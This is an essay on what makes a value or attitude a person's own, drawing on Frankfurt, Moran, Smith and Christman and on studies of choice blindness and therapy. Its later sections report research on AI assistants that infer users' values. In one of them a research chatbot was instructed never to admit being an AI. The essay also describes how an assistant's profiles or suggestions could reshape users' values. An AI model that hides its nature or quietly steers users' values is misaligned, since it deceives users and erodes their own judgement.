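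(There is also some disagreement about what Smith's view is a view *of*. Levy, in *The Good, the Bad and the Blameworthy*, contrasts it with Watson's later view that there are two kinds of responsibility, neither reducible to the other. He reads Smith and the philosopher T. M. Scanlon as recognising only one, which consists in an action or attitude being attributable to the person. Smith's 2012 article insists that the one kind is answerability and that it supports blame, not just verdicts on character.)

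### Managing a fear

Smith doesn't hold people answerable for genuine phobias, or for conditions such as obsessive-compulsive disorder. We may call a man disloyal for not visiting a friend in hospital, but we would take it back if we learned that he has severe obsessive-compulsive disorder and can't bring himself to go in.

She concedes that the case is difficult, because the man's fear of contamination seems to contain a mistaken judgement that the hospital is dangerous. To excuse him, she has to show that the fear isn't connected with his judgements in the right way, and she only outlines how she would do so.

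Moran's distinction between *internal* and *external* responsibility helps show how a person might need to be connected to a value for it to be his own. Suppose someone decides he really wants to put off a trip to Isfahan until he can stay longer than a week. He takes internal responsibility for this desire by letting it depend on what he thinks he has reason to do. If he learned that the things he wanted to see would be closed by then, he would ordinarily stop wanting to wait, without having to do anything else to get rid of the desire.

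The man with the spider phobia can't do this, because his fear doesn't respond to what he concludes about spiders. But Moran thinks he can still take some responsibility for it. He can book treatment and warn a friend before they rent a cottage together. This is external responsibility, in which a person tries to influence an attitude that he can't change by thinking about its object.

Taking external responsibility for an attitude is little evidence that the attitude is one's own. The man's wife could book the treatment and warn the friend without his fear becoming hers, and Moran observes that people can take this kind of responsibility for one another's beliefs. So when a person conscientiously manages an attitude he rejects, it reflects well on him but doesn't make the attitude his own in any stronger sense.

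Smith and Moran take different positions on the woman who holds egalitarian views but distrusts applicants because of their race. Smith holds her answerable for the distrust. Moran connects internal responsibility with avowal, and she can't avow the distrust, so for now she may only be able to take external responsibility for it, perhaps by having someone remove the names from the applications. These positions are compatible because a rejected applicant can fairly demand an answer that the woman isn't yet able to give.

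### The unwilling addict

Harry Frankfurt's work on identification is about whether a person takes a desire to be her own, and it is why philosophers so often ask when an attitude "belongs" to someone. T. M. Scanlon quotes its central idea, that when a person is passive with respect to something that happens in his body, its "moving principles" lie outside him and we don't attribute it to him in the strict sense. Frankfurt thinks the same is true of some events in a person's mind.

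Frankfurt describes a man who loses his temper during a friendly conversation and starts throwing dishes and books. After calming down, he says that the feeling came out of nowhere and that he wasn't himself. This could be a feeble excuse, but Frankfurt thinks it could also be accurate. If so, the rage is part of the man's mental history but still *external* to him.

Frankfurt's best-known case is the unwilling addict, who wants the drug but also wants to refrain, and wants the second desire to be the one that moves him. In wanting this, he identifies with the desire to refrain, so he can say that the force driving him to the drug is not his own. Frankfurt contrasts him with a *wanton* addict, who has the same two desires but doesn't care which one moves him. *Identification and Autonomy*, a dissertation on Frankfurt's work, treats addictions and compulsions as the paradigm cases of desires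 that people are alienated from.

Watson objected in 1975 that the addict's wish to be moved by one desire is just another desire, so it isn't clear why it should settle which desire is his own. If it needs the backing of a still higher desire, there is no obvious place to stop. Frankfurt later proposed that a person identifies with a desire if he is *satisfied* with it, meaning roughly that he has no tendency to try to change his psychological state. Satisfaction isn't a further attitude, so it doesn't need backing of its own. Taylor argues in *Identification and Quasi-Desires* that the later account also fails, because it still depends on a person's attitudes toward his own desires.

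Ruth's case shows why one might agree with him. She isn't satisfied with her drive for status, so on Frankfurt's account she doesn't identify with it. But she may have inherited her dissatisfaction from her parents. That possibility raises the same doubt about Frankfurt's account as about Watson's account of valuing.

Frankfurt's account fits Ruth's embarrassment and the way the addict sees himself, but it is hard to take literally as a claim about where the desire is. When a doctor taps someone's knee and his leg jumps, the hammer is outside him, but nothing comparable is outside the man who throws the dishes.

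### Ashamed, but it's mine

Disapproving of something in oneself does not necessarily make it external. Frankfurt himself allowed that someone may disapprove of a passion and still have to admit that it is unmistakably his. Moran makes the same point when he remarks on acknowledging a desire one is ashamed of.

Suppose a magistrate loves reading about other people's divorces. He is ashamed of this desire and doesn't think anything about divorces justifies it, so he doesn't endorse it. But he feels its pull, and he would never say that it came from nowhere. So a person can acknowledge a desire without endorsing it. Acknowledging it still takes more than accepting evidence that one has it, and the analysand has only accepted evidence of her feeling about Tom. Moran says in his 2004 replies that a person can be aware of an attitude by attribution without the ordinary sense that it is "one's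 own". He counts what it is to "identify" with an attitude among the questions that earlier accounts of self-knowledge had left open for him.

John Christman thinks "identify" is ambiguous. If identifying with a trait means acknowledging it, then an addict who admits to his craving identifies with it, which seems wrong. But if it means approving of the trait, then people fail to identify with many of their authentic traits, since few of us approve of everything about ourselves.

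Since the early 1990s, Christman has developed a weaker condition that also depends on a value's history. Roughly, a value can count as a person's own if she wouldn't be alienated from it after reflecting on how she came to have it. To be alienated, she would have to feel at odds with the value and want to repudiate it, not just lack enthusiasm for it. The reflection also has to be free of distortion, so it doesn't count if she is drugged, or if whoever gave her the value also controls how she thinks about it.

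A retired engineer, for example, reuses envelopes, though he knows it saves him almost nothing. When he thinks about where he got the habit, he remembers his grandmother steaming off stamps after the war, and he is rather glad to have it. He doesn't think his thrift is justified, but he isn't alienated from it. His neighbour spent ten years in a sect. When she learns that the recruiters deliberately kept new members short of sleep until they felt devoted, she is appalled and wants no part of the devotion she still sometimes feels.

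If Ruth remembered her father reading out other children's exam results at breakfast, she might feel sorry for her younger self, who badly wanted to be on his list. Her concern for status might then seem less alien to her, even though she still saw no value in status. Or she might feel that he had imposed it on her. Her brother can't tell from her record which she would feel, because the condition depends on how she *would* respond to something she hasn't yet thought about.

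Christman's account depends heavily on the requirement that reflection be undistorted. A woman whose family taught her that ambition is unbecoming may recoil from her own ambition when she considers its history. Her recoil could be a sound response, or it could be a result of that teaching. Christman can discount it in the second case, but only if he can say what makes reflection distorted without assuming in advance which of her values are her own.

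### Whose say it is

Suppose a guest gave up meat on Monday and comes to dinner on Friday. Her host has watched her enjoy lamb for twenty years and thinks she would probably eat it if he served it, but he should still make lentils. Although her liking for lamb is a larger part of her psychology than a four-day-old resolution, the resolution is her decision about what she eats.

Moran's account of first-person authority explains this fairly well. He says that someone who declares what he believes isn't mainly acting as an expert witness on his own psychology, because what he thinks is *his business*. If the guest were only a witness to her own appetite, the host could reasonably reply that he had better evidence than she did, but she wasn't predicting her appetite.

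A person's authority to say what she values has limits. If a guest says she has given up meat, but she has done this every January and was eating it again by February, her host may ask whether she means it before he throws out the lamb. By asking her, he still treats the question as hers to settle.

People can also choose to have their habits treated as their decision. A woman running late for lunch might text a friend, "Order me whatever I usually have." She has then authorised him to rely on the evidence of her past orders, whether or not she has ever thought about why she always orders the soup.

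### The analysand in all four senses

The table applies each sense to the analysand's feeling that Tom betrayed her. Identification has two rows because Frankfurt and Christman set different conditions for it.

| Sense of "her own" | What it takes | Is the feeling hers? |
|---|---|---|
| Part of her psychology | It helps to explain what she feels and does | Yes; it explains the dreams and the missed wedding |
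| Answerability (Smith) | It reflects something she treats as a reason | Probably, unless it works like a phobia |
| Identification (Frankfurt) | She sides with it, or is satisfied with it | No; she is in treatment partly because she isn't |
| Non-alienation (Christman) | She wouldn't repudiate it after reflecting on how it arose | Unclear until she has reflected |
| Her say (Moran) | She can speak for it by making up her mind about its object | No; she says that Tom did nothing wrong |

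Whether she is answerable depends on what would change the feeling. Suppose she hears that Tom tried to take the blame for the bracelet, and over the next month the dreams stop. Her feeling would then have been responding to what he did, even though she couldn't avow it, and Tom could fairly ask her why she had missed his wedding. If instead she learns everything about him and still dreams about locked houses, the feeling is more like a fear of spiders, and Smith would probably excuse her. So the more stubborn her feeling is, the less she has to answer for, which may seem strange but is how we already think about phobias.

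She could also come to meet Christman's condition without changing her view of Tom. She might think about being nine, with both her parents suddenly cold to her, and come to feel that of course a child would have blamed the cousin who told. The feeling could stop seeming foreign to her for that reason. She still couldn't say "He betrayed me", because she would still think he hadn't.

The difference in the last row matters to other people. If the analysand's sister is arranging a family lunch, she can reasonably seat Tom at the other end of the table, since sitting next to him might upset the analysand. But she can't tell Tom, "She thinks you betrayed her, and she'd rather you didn't come," because the analysand hasn't said this and would say the opposite if asked.

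### From answering for it to acting on it

Ruth admits that she has to answer for her concern with status, since she owes the beekeeper an explanation. Her brother might take a shortcut from there, arguing that the concern is therefore hers and that other people may act on it in her name, for instance by telling a recruiter that she is only interested in famous firms.

This argument uses "hers" in two senses. Ruth is answerable for her concern with status, so she can't disclaim it when somebody complains about what it led her to do. But the concern could be hers in that sense without expressing what she herself thinks matters.

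The inference fails badly in the case of the woman with egalitarian views. Suppose her secretary notices which applicants she turns down and starts removing similar applications from the pile, saying that this is what she wants. She is answerable for her pattern of rejections, but she has not given the secretary authority to continue it, and she would be right to be horrified.

Hubbs describes answering for an attitude as giving reasons that are at least meant to justify it. So when we ask someone to do this, we leave open whether she can, and we invite her to drop the attitude if she can't. The secretary acts as though the woman had already answered that race was a good reason.

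The brother therefore needs the further premise that Ruth has *authorised* him to act on her concern with status, either by endorsing it herself or by telling him to go by her record. He can't rely on the claim that people endorse whatever they are answerable for, because Smith's account denies it. Nor can he say that we may act in someone's name on any attitude that explains her behaviour, because then the secretary did nothing wrong. Once he has authorisation, he doesn't need to mention answerability. A nurse can say "He'd like some water" on behalf of a thirsty patient who has asked her to speak for him, and nobody thinks the patient has to justify being thirsty.

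The brother could object that if we count Ruth's concern with status against her when she drops a friend, it is unfair not to count it in her favour when someone is handing out jobs. He is partly right, because people can take her concern into account for her sake. For example, he can warn her before the prize shortlist comes out because he knows she sleeps badly. But he would be responding to a fact about her, not passing on her instructions.

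The same goes for Ruth's birthday. If he thinks the watch with the famous name would delight her, he can buy it as a present from himself, but he can't tell the rest of the family that she asked for it. It is harder to say what an AI assistant may do for her, since it does much of its work for her in her name.

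## Whether agreeing after being told shows the value was there before

In March, Ruth's brother told a recruiter that she was only interested in famous firms. She was furious, because she thought status was worthless and had never asked him to speak for her. By September she had come to think status was worth having. She said that people return your calls if they have heard of your firm, and that good work achieves little if nobody notices it. She told her brother that he had been right all along.

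He takes this as proof, but Ruth is speaking in September, and "all along" is a claim about March. At least three explanations fit what she says. She may have *discovered* a value she already had. She may have *made up her mind*, because her brother got her to think about status properly for the first time and she saw something worthwhile in it. Or his *telling* her may have produced the value, because someone she trusts kept describing her as a person who cares about status and she came to fit the description.

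The best evidence that Ruth discovered a value she already had comes from before he told her about it. If she found an old diary in which she defended taking the duller job on the grounds that it was good to work somewhere people had heard of, that would be strong evidence. Her conduct is weaker evidence, because everyone already agrees that she pursued status and only doubts whether she saw anything good in it.

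If Ruth made up her mind, she should be able to say what persuaded her, and her reasons should be about status rather than herself. Her view should also weaken if those reasons fail, for instance if she learns that people return calls from obscure firms just as quickly. If the value came from being told, it would depend on her brother instead. She would have agreed if he had told her, with equal confidence, that she really cared about independence, and she would start to doubt what he had said if she learned that he was only guessing.

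The explanations can each be partly true, and which ones are possible depends on what valuing is. On the surface-account, Ruth probably valued status in March, so she could discover that she did. On Watson's 1975 account, she valued status only if she judged it good. She could then discover the value only if she had judged status good in March while sincerely denying it, and her brother's evidence about jobs and beekeepers did not show that she had.

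### Accepting an interpretation and working it through

Freud learned to distrust agreement because his patients could accept an interpretation and carry on as before. In 1910 he compared giving them such information to handing out menus during a famine. A patient who accepts an interpretation still has her resistance, which is whatever has kept her from noticing the feeling, and naming it doesn't remove it. She has to experience the resistance repeatedly until she can recognise it as it happens. In a 1914 paper, Freud called this process *working through*.

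Suppose the analysand agrees in May that she feels betrayed by Tom. In June she is too busy to answer an invitation from him, and sees the connection only a week later. In August her analyst moves an appointment, and she accuses him of going behind her back. This time she notices the connection as she speaks, without the analyst pointing it out.

This is better evidence of an earlier feeling than her agreement in May, because she found the feeling where nobody had told her to look. It isn't conclusive, because a patient who expects to find betrayal may start finding it everywhere, as Mr A did without any prompting. Freud wrote in 1937 that a patient's plain "yes" was worth little unless she then produced new memories that fitted and extended the interpretation.

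New memories are not a reliable check either. *Lasting False Beliefs and Their Behavioral Consequences* describes an experiment in which psychologists falsely suggested to 180 people that egg salad had made them ill as children. A significant minority came to believe this after initially denying it, and they ate less egg salad, even four months later. So a false suggestion can produce both a belief about one's past and behavior that fits it. Although most participants did not come to believe the story, the analysand would do better with a memory that somebody else can check, such as her sister's recollection that she refused to sit next to Tom the Christmas after the bracelet.

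### Whether an insight has to be true to help

Freud also defended his interpretations by arguing that they would help a patient overcome her conflicts only if they tallied with something real in her. If he was right, her recovery would be evidence that the feeling had been there.

In *Association Between Insight and Outcome of Psychotherapy*, Jennissen, Huber and colleagues (2018) combined 22 studies covering 1,112 patients and found that patients with more insight tended to do better. They defined insight as a patient's understanding of how their past affects their present, of their usual patterns in relationships, and of how both relate to their symptoms. The correlation was 0.31 (95% confidence interval 0.22 to 0.40), which means that insight is associated with roughly a tenth of the variation in outcomes (0.31 squared is about 0.1). They note that this is about as strong as the association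 for established factors such as a good working relationship with the therapist.

The studies used 18 different measures of insight, and 11 of the 23 results were not statistically significant on their own. Jennissen and colleagues also stress that a correlation doesn't show that insight made patients better. Patients may see themselves more clearly because they feel better, or something else may improve both.

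Studies that follow patients over time can help show whether insight comes before improvement. *Becoming Aware Through Internal Exploration* reports a randomised trial in which patients in psychodynamic therapy who gained insight in the first two months had a larger drop in depression over the next three months. In *Insight Into Insight in Psychotherapy*, an editorial on the meta-analysis, Høglend (2018) describes his own group's finding that when therapists discussed their relationship with the patient, patients gained more insight and later improved.

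Even if insight does help, it doesn't follow that the insights are true. In 16 of the 22 studies, clinicians rated how much insight a patient had. A clinician who thinks that the analysand feels betrayed will presumably give her a higher rating once she agrees. If this story were false but consoling, and relieved her symptoms, her case would add to the correlation just as it would if the story were true. Høglend also notes that most meta-analyses find different kinds of therapy equally effective. Therapists from different schools would often tell the same patient different things about herself. They might all be right, but if she would have recovered equally well with any of them, we can't tell from her recovery which of them found what was already there.

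### What a therapist knows in advance

A doctor who knows a patient's blood group can give her that knowledge by telling her. Doyle (2020), in *Aiding self-knowledge*, asks why therapy so often doesn't work this way, given that patients see therapists partly because therapists are likely to know the patients' minds.

Doyle argues that the therapist's knowledge is sometimes *proleptic*, meaning that it anticipates attitudes the patient would hold if she reflected in certain ways. The patient's self-knowledge can't be proleptic, so the therapist can't give it to her by telling her.

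Suppose a therapist tells his patient, "You want to leave your job," but knows only that she would want to leave once she had thought honestly about her last five years there. She can believe him completely and still not know that she wants to leave, because she may not want to yet. She has learned only that thinking honestly about those years would lead her to want to leave. To learn more than that, she has to do the thinking herself.

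If she ends up wanting to leave, the therapist's prediction was right. But her agreement doesn't show that she already wanted to leave when he made it. Similarly, a forecast of rain for Sunday can be right even if it was dry on Saturday when the forecast was made.

Doyle's claim is limited to certain circumstances, and much of what Ruth's brother knew was of another kind. He knew what she had done and could tell her about it, and she believed him after going through his evidence. But he could not make her see something in status by telling her. If he meant in March only that she pursued status, he was right then, whether or not she later changed her mind. If he meant that she would see the point of status once she gave it a fair hearing, she has now proved him right, but "all along" is the wrong phrase for that.

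### Self-interpretations that make themselves true

In the second chapter of *Authority and Estrangement*, Moran considers whether a person's interpretation of her own state can help make that state what it is. Sometimes it can. A guest at a party who wonders whether she is uncomfortable, and decides that she is, becomes uncomfortable if she wasn't already. Someone who concludes that she has mixed feelings about a friend may have them from then on because she reached that conclusion.

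Moran points out that such descriptions tend to be unflattering and work by a kind of contamination. Suspecting that she isn't quite at ease is enough to make a person less at ease, but nobody becomes perfectly relaxed by concluding that she is. He therefore denies that mental life generally works this way.

He thinks that an interpretation can also change an attitude without making it match the interpretation. A man who comes to see his pride as sinful has a different sort of pride from a man who is pleased with his, whether or not pride is a sin. Merely trying out the description would not change his pride; he must believe that it is sinful.

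Valuing status is quite unlike being uncomfortable at a party, because Ruth can't acquire eleven years of choices by deciding in September that she has the value. But Moran's point about pride fits her well. In March she lay awake over a colleague's prize and thought herself ridiculous. If she now thinks that anyone in her position would mind, she experiences the feeling as merited, which is one of Scheffler's conditions for valuing that she didn't meet before. She may have come to meet it by accepting what her brother told her. Her value in September would then have grown out of what he found in March, though she didn't yet have the value at that time.

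Moran's theoretical and deliberative questions are easy to confuse. Her brother's evidence was the right sort of help if Ruth was asking the theoretical question of what she already valued. To answer the deliberative question of what to value, she needed to think about status. Because the conversation had begun with his evidence, she might then have mistaken her conclusion for a discovery about what she already valued.

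### Defending an answer one never gave

Nobody can repeat Ruth's year with a different brother, but psychologists have done something similar by telling people they hold views opposite to the ones they just expressed.

Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012), in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, stopped 160 people in a park and asked them to fill in a short survey. Half rated their agreement with twelve moral principles and half with statements about twelve current moral issues, on a scale from 1 to 9. The experimenters then asked them to turn back to the first page, read three of their answers aloud and explain them. By then, a slip of paper had come off the page and stuck to the back of the clipboard, reversing two of the three statements. Someone who had agreed that governments should be forbidden to monitor e-mail on a large scale now appeared to have agreed that they should be permitted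 to.

Participants corrected 47 per cent of the reversals, counting cases in which they said only afterwards that something had felt wrong. Those who noticed something usually assumed they had misread the statement. However, 69 per cent of all participants accepted at least one reversal, and many then argued coherently for the opposite of what they had said a few minutes earlier. The psychologists call this failure to notice *choice blindness*.

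People missed reversals even of answers they seemed to care about. They corrected a reversed answer more often when they had originally agreed or disagreed strongly, but they still missed almost a third of the reversed answers at the very ends of the scale. People who described their moral opinions as strong were no better at noticing.

Unlike therapy, this experiment includes a record of what the person said before anyone told her anything. It therefore shows directly that she can sincerely endorse a view and give good reasons for it minutes after saying the opposite. One might object that a survey answer is a poor guide to what a person thinks. Perhaps she saw something in both sides, and arguing for one brought out a view she partly held. That may well be true of many participants, but it would not help Ruth's brother. If Ruth would have endorsed the opposite view just as readily, and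 with as much to support it, her endorsement is very weak evidence of what she thought in March.

The change can also last. Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues (2018), in *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes*, altered some of their participants' answers on political issues. In the first of their two experiments, with 140 people, they asked one group only to confirm the altered answers and another to give reasons for them as well. When both groups rated the same issues a week later, they had moved towards the altered answers, and those who had given reasons had moved further. In his doctoral thesis, *The malleability of political attitudes*, Strandberg (2020) also identifies this kind of reasoning as an important part of how the change happens.

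This is awkward, because a considerate friend would naturally ask Ruth what status means to her. If she doesn't already value status, answering may lead her to value it, even though the question seems like a way to check whether she does.

*Depolarizing American voters* suggests that participants treat their supposed answers as behaviour to explain, and infer the reasons they must have had. Bem said much the same about the students who were paid a dollar to call a dull task fun. The paper also acknowledges that the effect may be only momentary.

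Experiments in Sweden and Argentina produced partly different results. During a Swedish election campaign, Hall, Strandberg and colleagues (2013), in *How the Polls Can Be Both Spot On and Dead Wrong*, altered participants' answers on issues that divided the two main coalitions, and participants detected no more than 22 per cent of the changes. Rieznik, Moscovich and colleagues (2017), in *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions*, ran a similar experiment in Argentina but, unlike the Swedish researchers, found no change in how people intended to vote. Participants were also less confident in the altered answers than in their real ones, even when they hadn't noticed the alteration.

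So how firmly a person agrees may still partly reflect their original attitude. If Ruth says yes to her brother but sounds less sure than she does about her friends, he should pay attention to the difference.

### Labels that fit what a person has done

The people in the park accepted answers that were simply false. Ruth's brother had real evidence, and one might hope that this protects her.

A 2016 study by Summers, Smith and Reczek bears on this hope. They studied advertisements that companies choose for people based on their browsing. Someone who knows that an advertisement was chosen for her in this way can infer what sort of person the company takes her to be. The researchers found that people adjusted their view of themselves to fit this label, and that the new view affected what they wanted to buy and other behaviour related to the label. This happened only when the label was plausibly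 connected to what they had already done.

That condition seems to rule out the crudest worry, that a company could turn anyone into anything by showing her an advertisement. But it also means that a label is more likely to change someone if it is partly right. A woman who has looked at two pairs of walking boots may come to think of herself as an outdoor person when an advertisement treats her as one, and then start spending her weekends in the hills. Her browsing was real evidence, but the label also changed how she saw herself and what she did. Ruth's brother had far more evidence than that, so he was probably right about her habits. For the same reason, what he said could have changed her.

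### How "Who's in Charge?" draws the line

An AI assistant can tell a great many people what they value. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of harm in 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. Some of the researchers work at Anthropic, which makes Claude.

They count a value judgement as distorted if it isn't authentic to the person's own values. They acknowledge that a transcript usually doesn't show what those values are, so they rate the *potential* for distortion by how far the user hands her moral judgement over to Claude. The rating is "none" if Claude helps the user clarify her own values and offers several perspectives without imposing a verdict. It is "mild" if she occasionally asks Claude's opinion but keeps the last word, "moderate" if she regularly treats Claude as the judge of right and wrong, and "severe"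 if she systematically leaves moral judgement to it.

Severe cases made up between one in ten thousand and one in a thousand conversations. Users in the moderate and severe cases nearly always asked for the verdicts, most often about people in their lives, and rarely pushed back. Sharma and colleagues also rated two other dangers, that Claude might distort a user's beliefs about reality or take over actions that ought to express her values. About 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle were rated moderate or severe for at least one of the three dangers.

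They then looked for signs, such as regret, that the harm had actually happened. They found such signs for actions in 0.018 per cent of conversations and for beliefs about reality in 0.048 per cent, but found none for value judgements. They warn against reading this as good news, because they could detect the harm only if the user showed signs of it in the same conversation. This limit is particularly serious for values. Someone who has sent a message that Claude wrote can look back and say, as some users did, "it wasn't me", but someone whose values have shifted will judge the shift by her new values and may see nothing to regret.

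The ratings came from another Claude model. More than 95 per cent of them fell within one level of a human's rating, but there are only four levels, so a classifier that always answered "mild" would be within one level on every conversation except the severe ones. The difference between helping a user clarify her values and beginning to influence them is the difference between "none" and "mild". These levels are adjacent, so a rating that confused the two would still count as within one level.

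Even a perfect classifier could not show whether someone held a value before the conversation. Suppose Ruth asks Claude why she keeps turning down interesting jobs. Claude goes through several possibilities, mentions that status seems to come up a lot, and asks her what she makes of that. "Yes," she writes, "I suppose it does matter to me." Most people would call this clarifying, and it would probably get the lowest rating. But the rating only concerns who did the judging, and the transcript would read the same whether she had recognised an old value or started to acquire a new one.

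Her approval wouldn't settle it either. Sharma and colleagues looked at a separate set of conversations that users had chosen to rate, and found that those with moderate or severe potential for harm got more approval than average.

### What September can show about March

Ruth's agreement is still some evidence about March. How much depends on how likely she was to agree if her brother was wrong.

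Suppose he thought in March that there was a 50 per cent chance that she already saw something worthwhile in status. Suppose also that she would have come to agree nine times out of ten if he was right, and half the time if he was wrong. Her agreement then multiplies the odds that he was right by 0.9/0.5, or 1.8, which raises the probability to about 64 per cent. If she would have agreed only one time in ten when he was wrong, the probability would rise to 90 per cent.

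Nobody knows the correct figure for Ruth. The people in the park accepted a reversed answer about half the time, but they were looking at what seemed to be their own survey and had only a few moments to think about it. Ruth has had six months, which gave her time to object but also exposed her to her brother's influence. The figure would be higher for someone who usually gives way to him and lower for someone who has always argued with him.

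Her own memory of March is weaker evidence than she may feel it is. She now remembers always having had a soft spot for the famous firm, but she has spent months hearing that she did. The diary would be much better evidence, and so would the testimony of a friend who heard her defend the firm years before her brother said anything.

Her endorsement is much better evidence of what she values in September. If she is sincere, and would change her view if her reasons failed, then she does now think status is worth having. Her brother's role in starting her thinking about it doesn't count against the value, since people get many of their best values from somebody else. On Christman's account, what matters is whether she would reject the value if she knew how she had acquired it. She might not mind that her brother nagged her, but she might mind a good deal if he had invented half the evidence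 because he wanted her to keep earning.

So Ruth's brother can tell the next recruiter that she likes famous firms, if she is happy for him to speak for her. He still had no right to tell the last one. Ruth may say she is glad he did, and mean it, but in March she would have told the recruiter the opposite.

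## How AI systems infer a user's values, and what behaviour leaves open

Ruth's brother, who had known her for decades, told her that she cared about prestige. An AI assistant may have only a few weeks of her messages, but it can ascribe values to her in much the same way, from what she says and does.

Yun, Su and Wang (2026), in *AI and My Values*, describe a research chatbot called Day in enough detail to trace an inferred value from a casual remark to its later use. Commercial assistants may differ at any step.

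### From a conversation to a user profile

The researchers instructed Day to behave like a good friend, to bring up new topics, and never to admit to being an AI. The instructions didn't mention values. People chatted with Day about their evenings, jobs and friends, and the system stored every message.

A language model then went through the messages a few at a time and picked out topics, such as work-life balance or napping in public. Software merged nearly identical topics, and the model filed each one under an area of life, such as work or leisure. The model also rated how positively the person had talked about each topic and explained each rating, with links to the messages it was based on.

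To get from topics to values, the researchers used a theory by the psychologist Shalom Schwartz. He distinguishes 19 values, including achievement, tradition and freedom to decide for oneself, and measures them with a questionnaire of 57 statements, three for each value. One of the statements about achievement is "It is important to her to be very successful." A model read each person's chats and answered all 57 statements as if it were that person, from 1 ("not like me at all") to 6 ("very much like me"). The average of the three answers gives a score for the value. (The researchers then subtract the person's average over all 57 statements, because some people agree with nearly everything.)

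A separate process produced the profile. At the start of each new chat, a model read everything the person had written and wrote two or three paragraphs about her, along with a list of shared memories and some goals for the conversation. Software added all this to Day's instructions, so it affected what Day said next.

Reusing the profile this way could make a mistake hard to correct. Suppose a profile wrongly describes Ruth as ambitious. Day then asks about her career more often than about her friends, she answers politely, and the next profile is based on even more talk about her career.

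### Twenty people and their profiles

Yun and colleagues recruited 20 people in their twenties, with 15 cultural identities between them, through personal and professional networks. On average, participants each sent 159 messages to the chatbot Day over about 24 days, although this period was meant to last a month. They also filled in Schwartz's questionnaire themselves. In a long interview afterwards, they saw what the models had inferred from their chats.

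In one part of the interview, participants rated AI-written answers to five questions by how much each answer was like them. One question was about the responsibilities of the wealthy, one was about community versus individual freedom, and three were questions the participant would use to vet a new friend. Four "personas" answered each question, and participants didn't know which persona wrote which answer. One persona drew on the participant's chats, another only on her questionnaire scores, and another on random scores. The last was meant to answer as her opposite.

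Converted to a scale from 0 to 100 per cent, the ratings averaged 77 for the chat persona, 73 for the questionnaire persona, 51 for the random one and 35 for the opposite. So the persona based on weeks of conversation scored only slightly higher than the one based on 19 numbers, and even the random persona, which used no information about the participant, scored about 50. The ratings also reflect style as well as values, as Yun and colleagues acknowledge. A participant might rate an answer highly because it began with "hmm", as her own messages do, even if she disagreed with part of it.

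A better test compares the model's answers to the questionnaire with the participants' own. The two sets of answers matched exactly 30.1 per cent of the time and were within one point of each other 63.6 per cent of the time, though the one-point margin is lenient, as it was for the ratings of Claude's conversations. Across the values, the rank correlation between the two sets of scores was about 0.58, which Yun and colleagues call moderate.

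Agreement also varied a lot between values. On a measure that corrects for chance, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement, the model scored 0.48 on humility, its best result, but only 0.01 on the freedom to develop one's own ideas. It still came within one point on the latter 74.6 per cent of the time. Most participants probably rated that value highly, so the model could get close to all of them without telling them apart.

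The model also tended to overstate how much people valued autonomy and understate how much they valued tradition and power. Yun and colleagues think it probably picked up this tendency from its training data. A user who goes to temple with her parents every week but talks to her assistant mainly about job applications could easily end up with the profile of someone who wants to go her own way.

Some of the individual errors show how such inferences go wrong.

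| Statement | Model's score | Participant's score | What the model relied on |
|---|---|---|---|
| It is important to him to be wealthy | 2 | 5 | He had mentioned a cheap but good kebab |
| It is important to him that his country is secure and stable | 2 | 5 | He had never brought it up |
| It is important to her that no one should ever shame her | 6 | 3 | She had said she was embarrassed to exist |
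| It is important to him to have the power to make people do what he wants | 5 | 2 | He had enjoyed "psychoanalysing" Day |

The second error is the most worrying, because people leave most of what they care about out of any one conversation. Day also chose many of the topics, which partly explains why one participant said nothing about his country. When he read the model's explanation that national security wasn't something he thought about, he began to agree with it. He may have learned something about himself, or he may have been talked into it, like the people who defended survey answers they had never given.

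### Who is right when they disagree

Participants also compared two charts of their values without knowing where they came from. Fifteen of the 20 thought the chart from their own questionnaire represented them better, and five preferred the one the model had inferred. In a follow-up published in March, *AI Phenomenology for Understanding Human-AI Experiences Across Eras*, Yun, Taranova and colleagues (2026) report that one of the five realised she had misread some of the survey questions, which the model had interpreted correctly. Another attributed her cautious answers to a Korean habit of choosing something in the middle.

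So when a model's output differs from a person's questionnaire answers, the answers may be wrong. If Ruth had filled in the questionnaire in March, she would have denied that protecting her public image or having her achievements recognised was important to her. The study would have marked down a model that inferred these values from the famous firm and the sleepless week, and given a good score to one that relied on what she said about herself. Agreement with self-report therefore can't measure how well a model finds values that people sincerely deny.

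One participant's case was roughly the reverse of Ruth's. She gave herself 5 out of 6 for caring about nature, and the model gave her 2. She thought the model's score was fair, because she did care about nature but wasn't doing much for it. The difference between the scores may not reflect a disagreement about any fact, since accounts of valuing differ over how much a person has to do about something to value it.

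Thirteen of the 20 participants left the study convinced that AI can understand human values. (Seven thought that AI can *have* them, and 17 worried about companies using the technology to build profiles.) Their conviction is weak evidence that the profiles were accurate, because they had just read many fluent explanations of themselves. Yun and colleagues say that such judgements reflect participants' experience and don't verify the model's accuracy.

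### What people look at and what they ask for

Participants at least told Day things in their own words. A social media feed relies mostly on what people do, and treats a reply or a pause over a post as a sign that the user wants to see more like it. Economists call preferences inferred in this way *revealed preferences*, in contrast to the *stated preferences* people report when asked.

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, compared the tweets that Twitter (now X) predicted users would engage with to the tweets those users said they wanted to see. Between 11 and 27 February 2023, they collected two sets of tweets for each of 806 American users. One set was the first ten tweets that Twitter's ranking algorithm would have shown the user, based on predicted engagement. The other was the ten most recent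 tweets from accounts the user followed. Participants saw both sets mixed in random order and said, for each tweet, whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

Overall, participants liked the tweets chosen by Twitter's algorithm slightly more than those in the chronological set, by 0.06 standard deviations. But they liked the algorithm's political tweets less than the chronological ones, by 0.18 standard deviations. The political tweets it chose were also considerably angrier. Twitter's experiments had found that people spent more time on the site with the ranked feed, so time spent was a poor guide to which political tweets people said they wanted.

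These differences are small and don't support the common complaint that such feeds mostly show people things they don't want. The participants were also younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in general. But even a small difference shows that an assistant can't infer a person's preferences from her attention alone.

An assistant could instead go by what people say they want. Milli and colleagues tried this by selecting the ten tweets each participant said they most wanted to see. The result was less angry and less partisan. Hostility towards the participant's own side fell, but hostility towards the other side stayed roughly the same. People may sincerely want to read insults about their opponents, so asking them what they want won't always reveal gentler preferences.

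### Goals and ways of choosing

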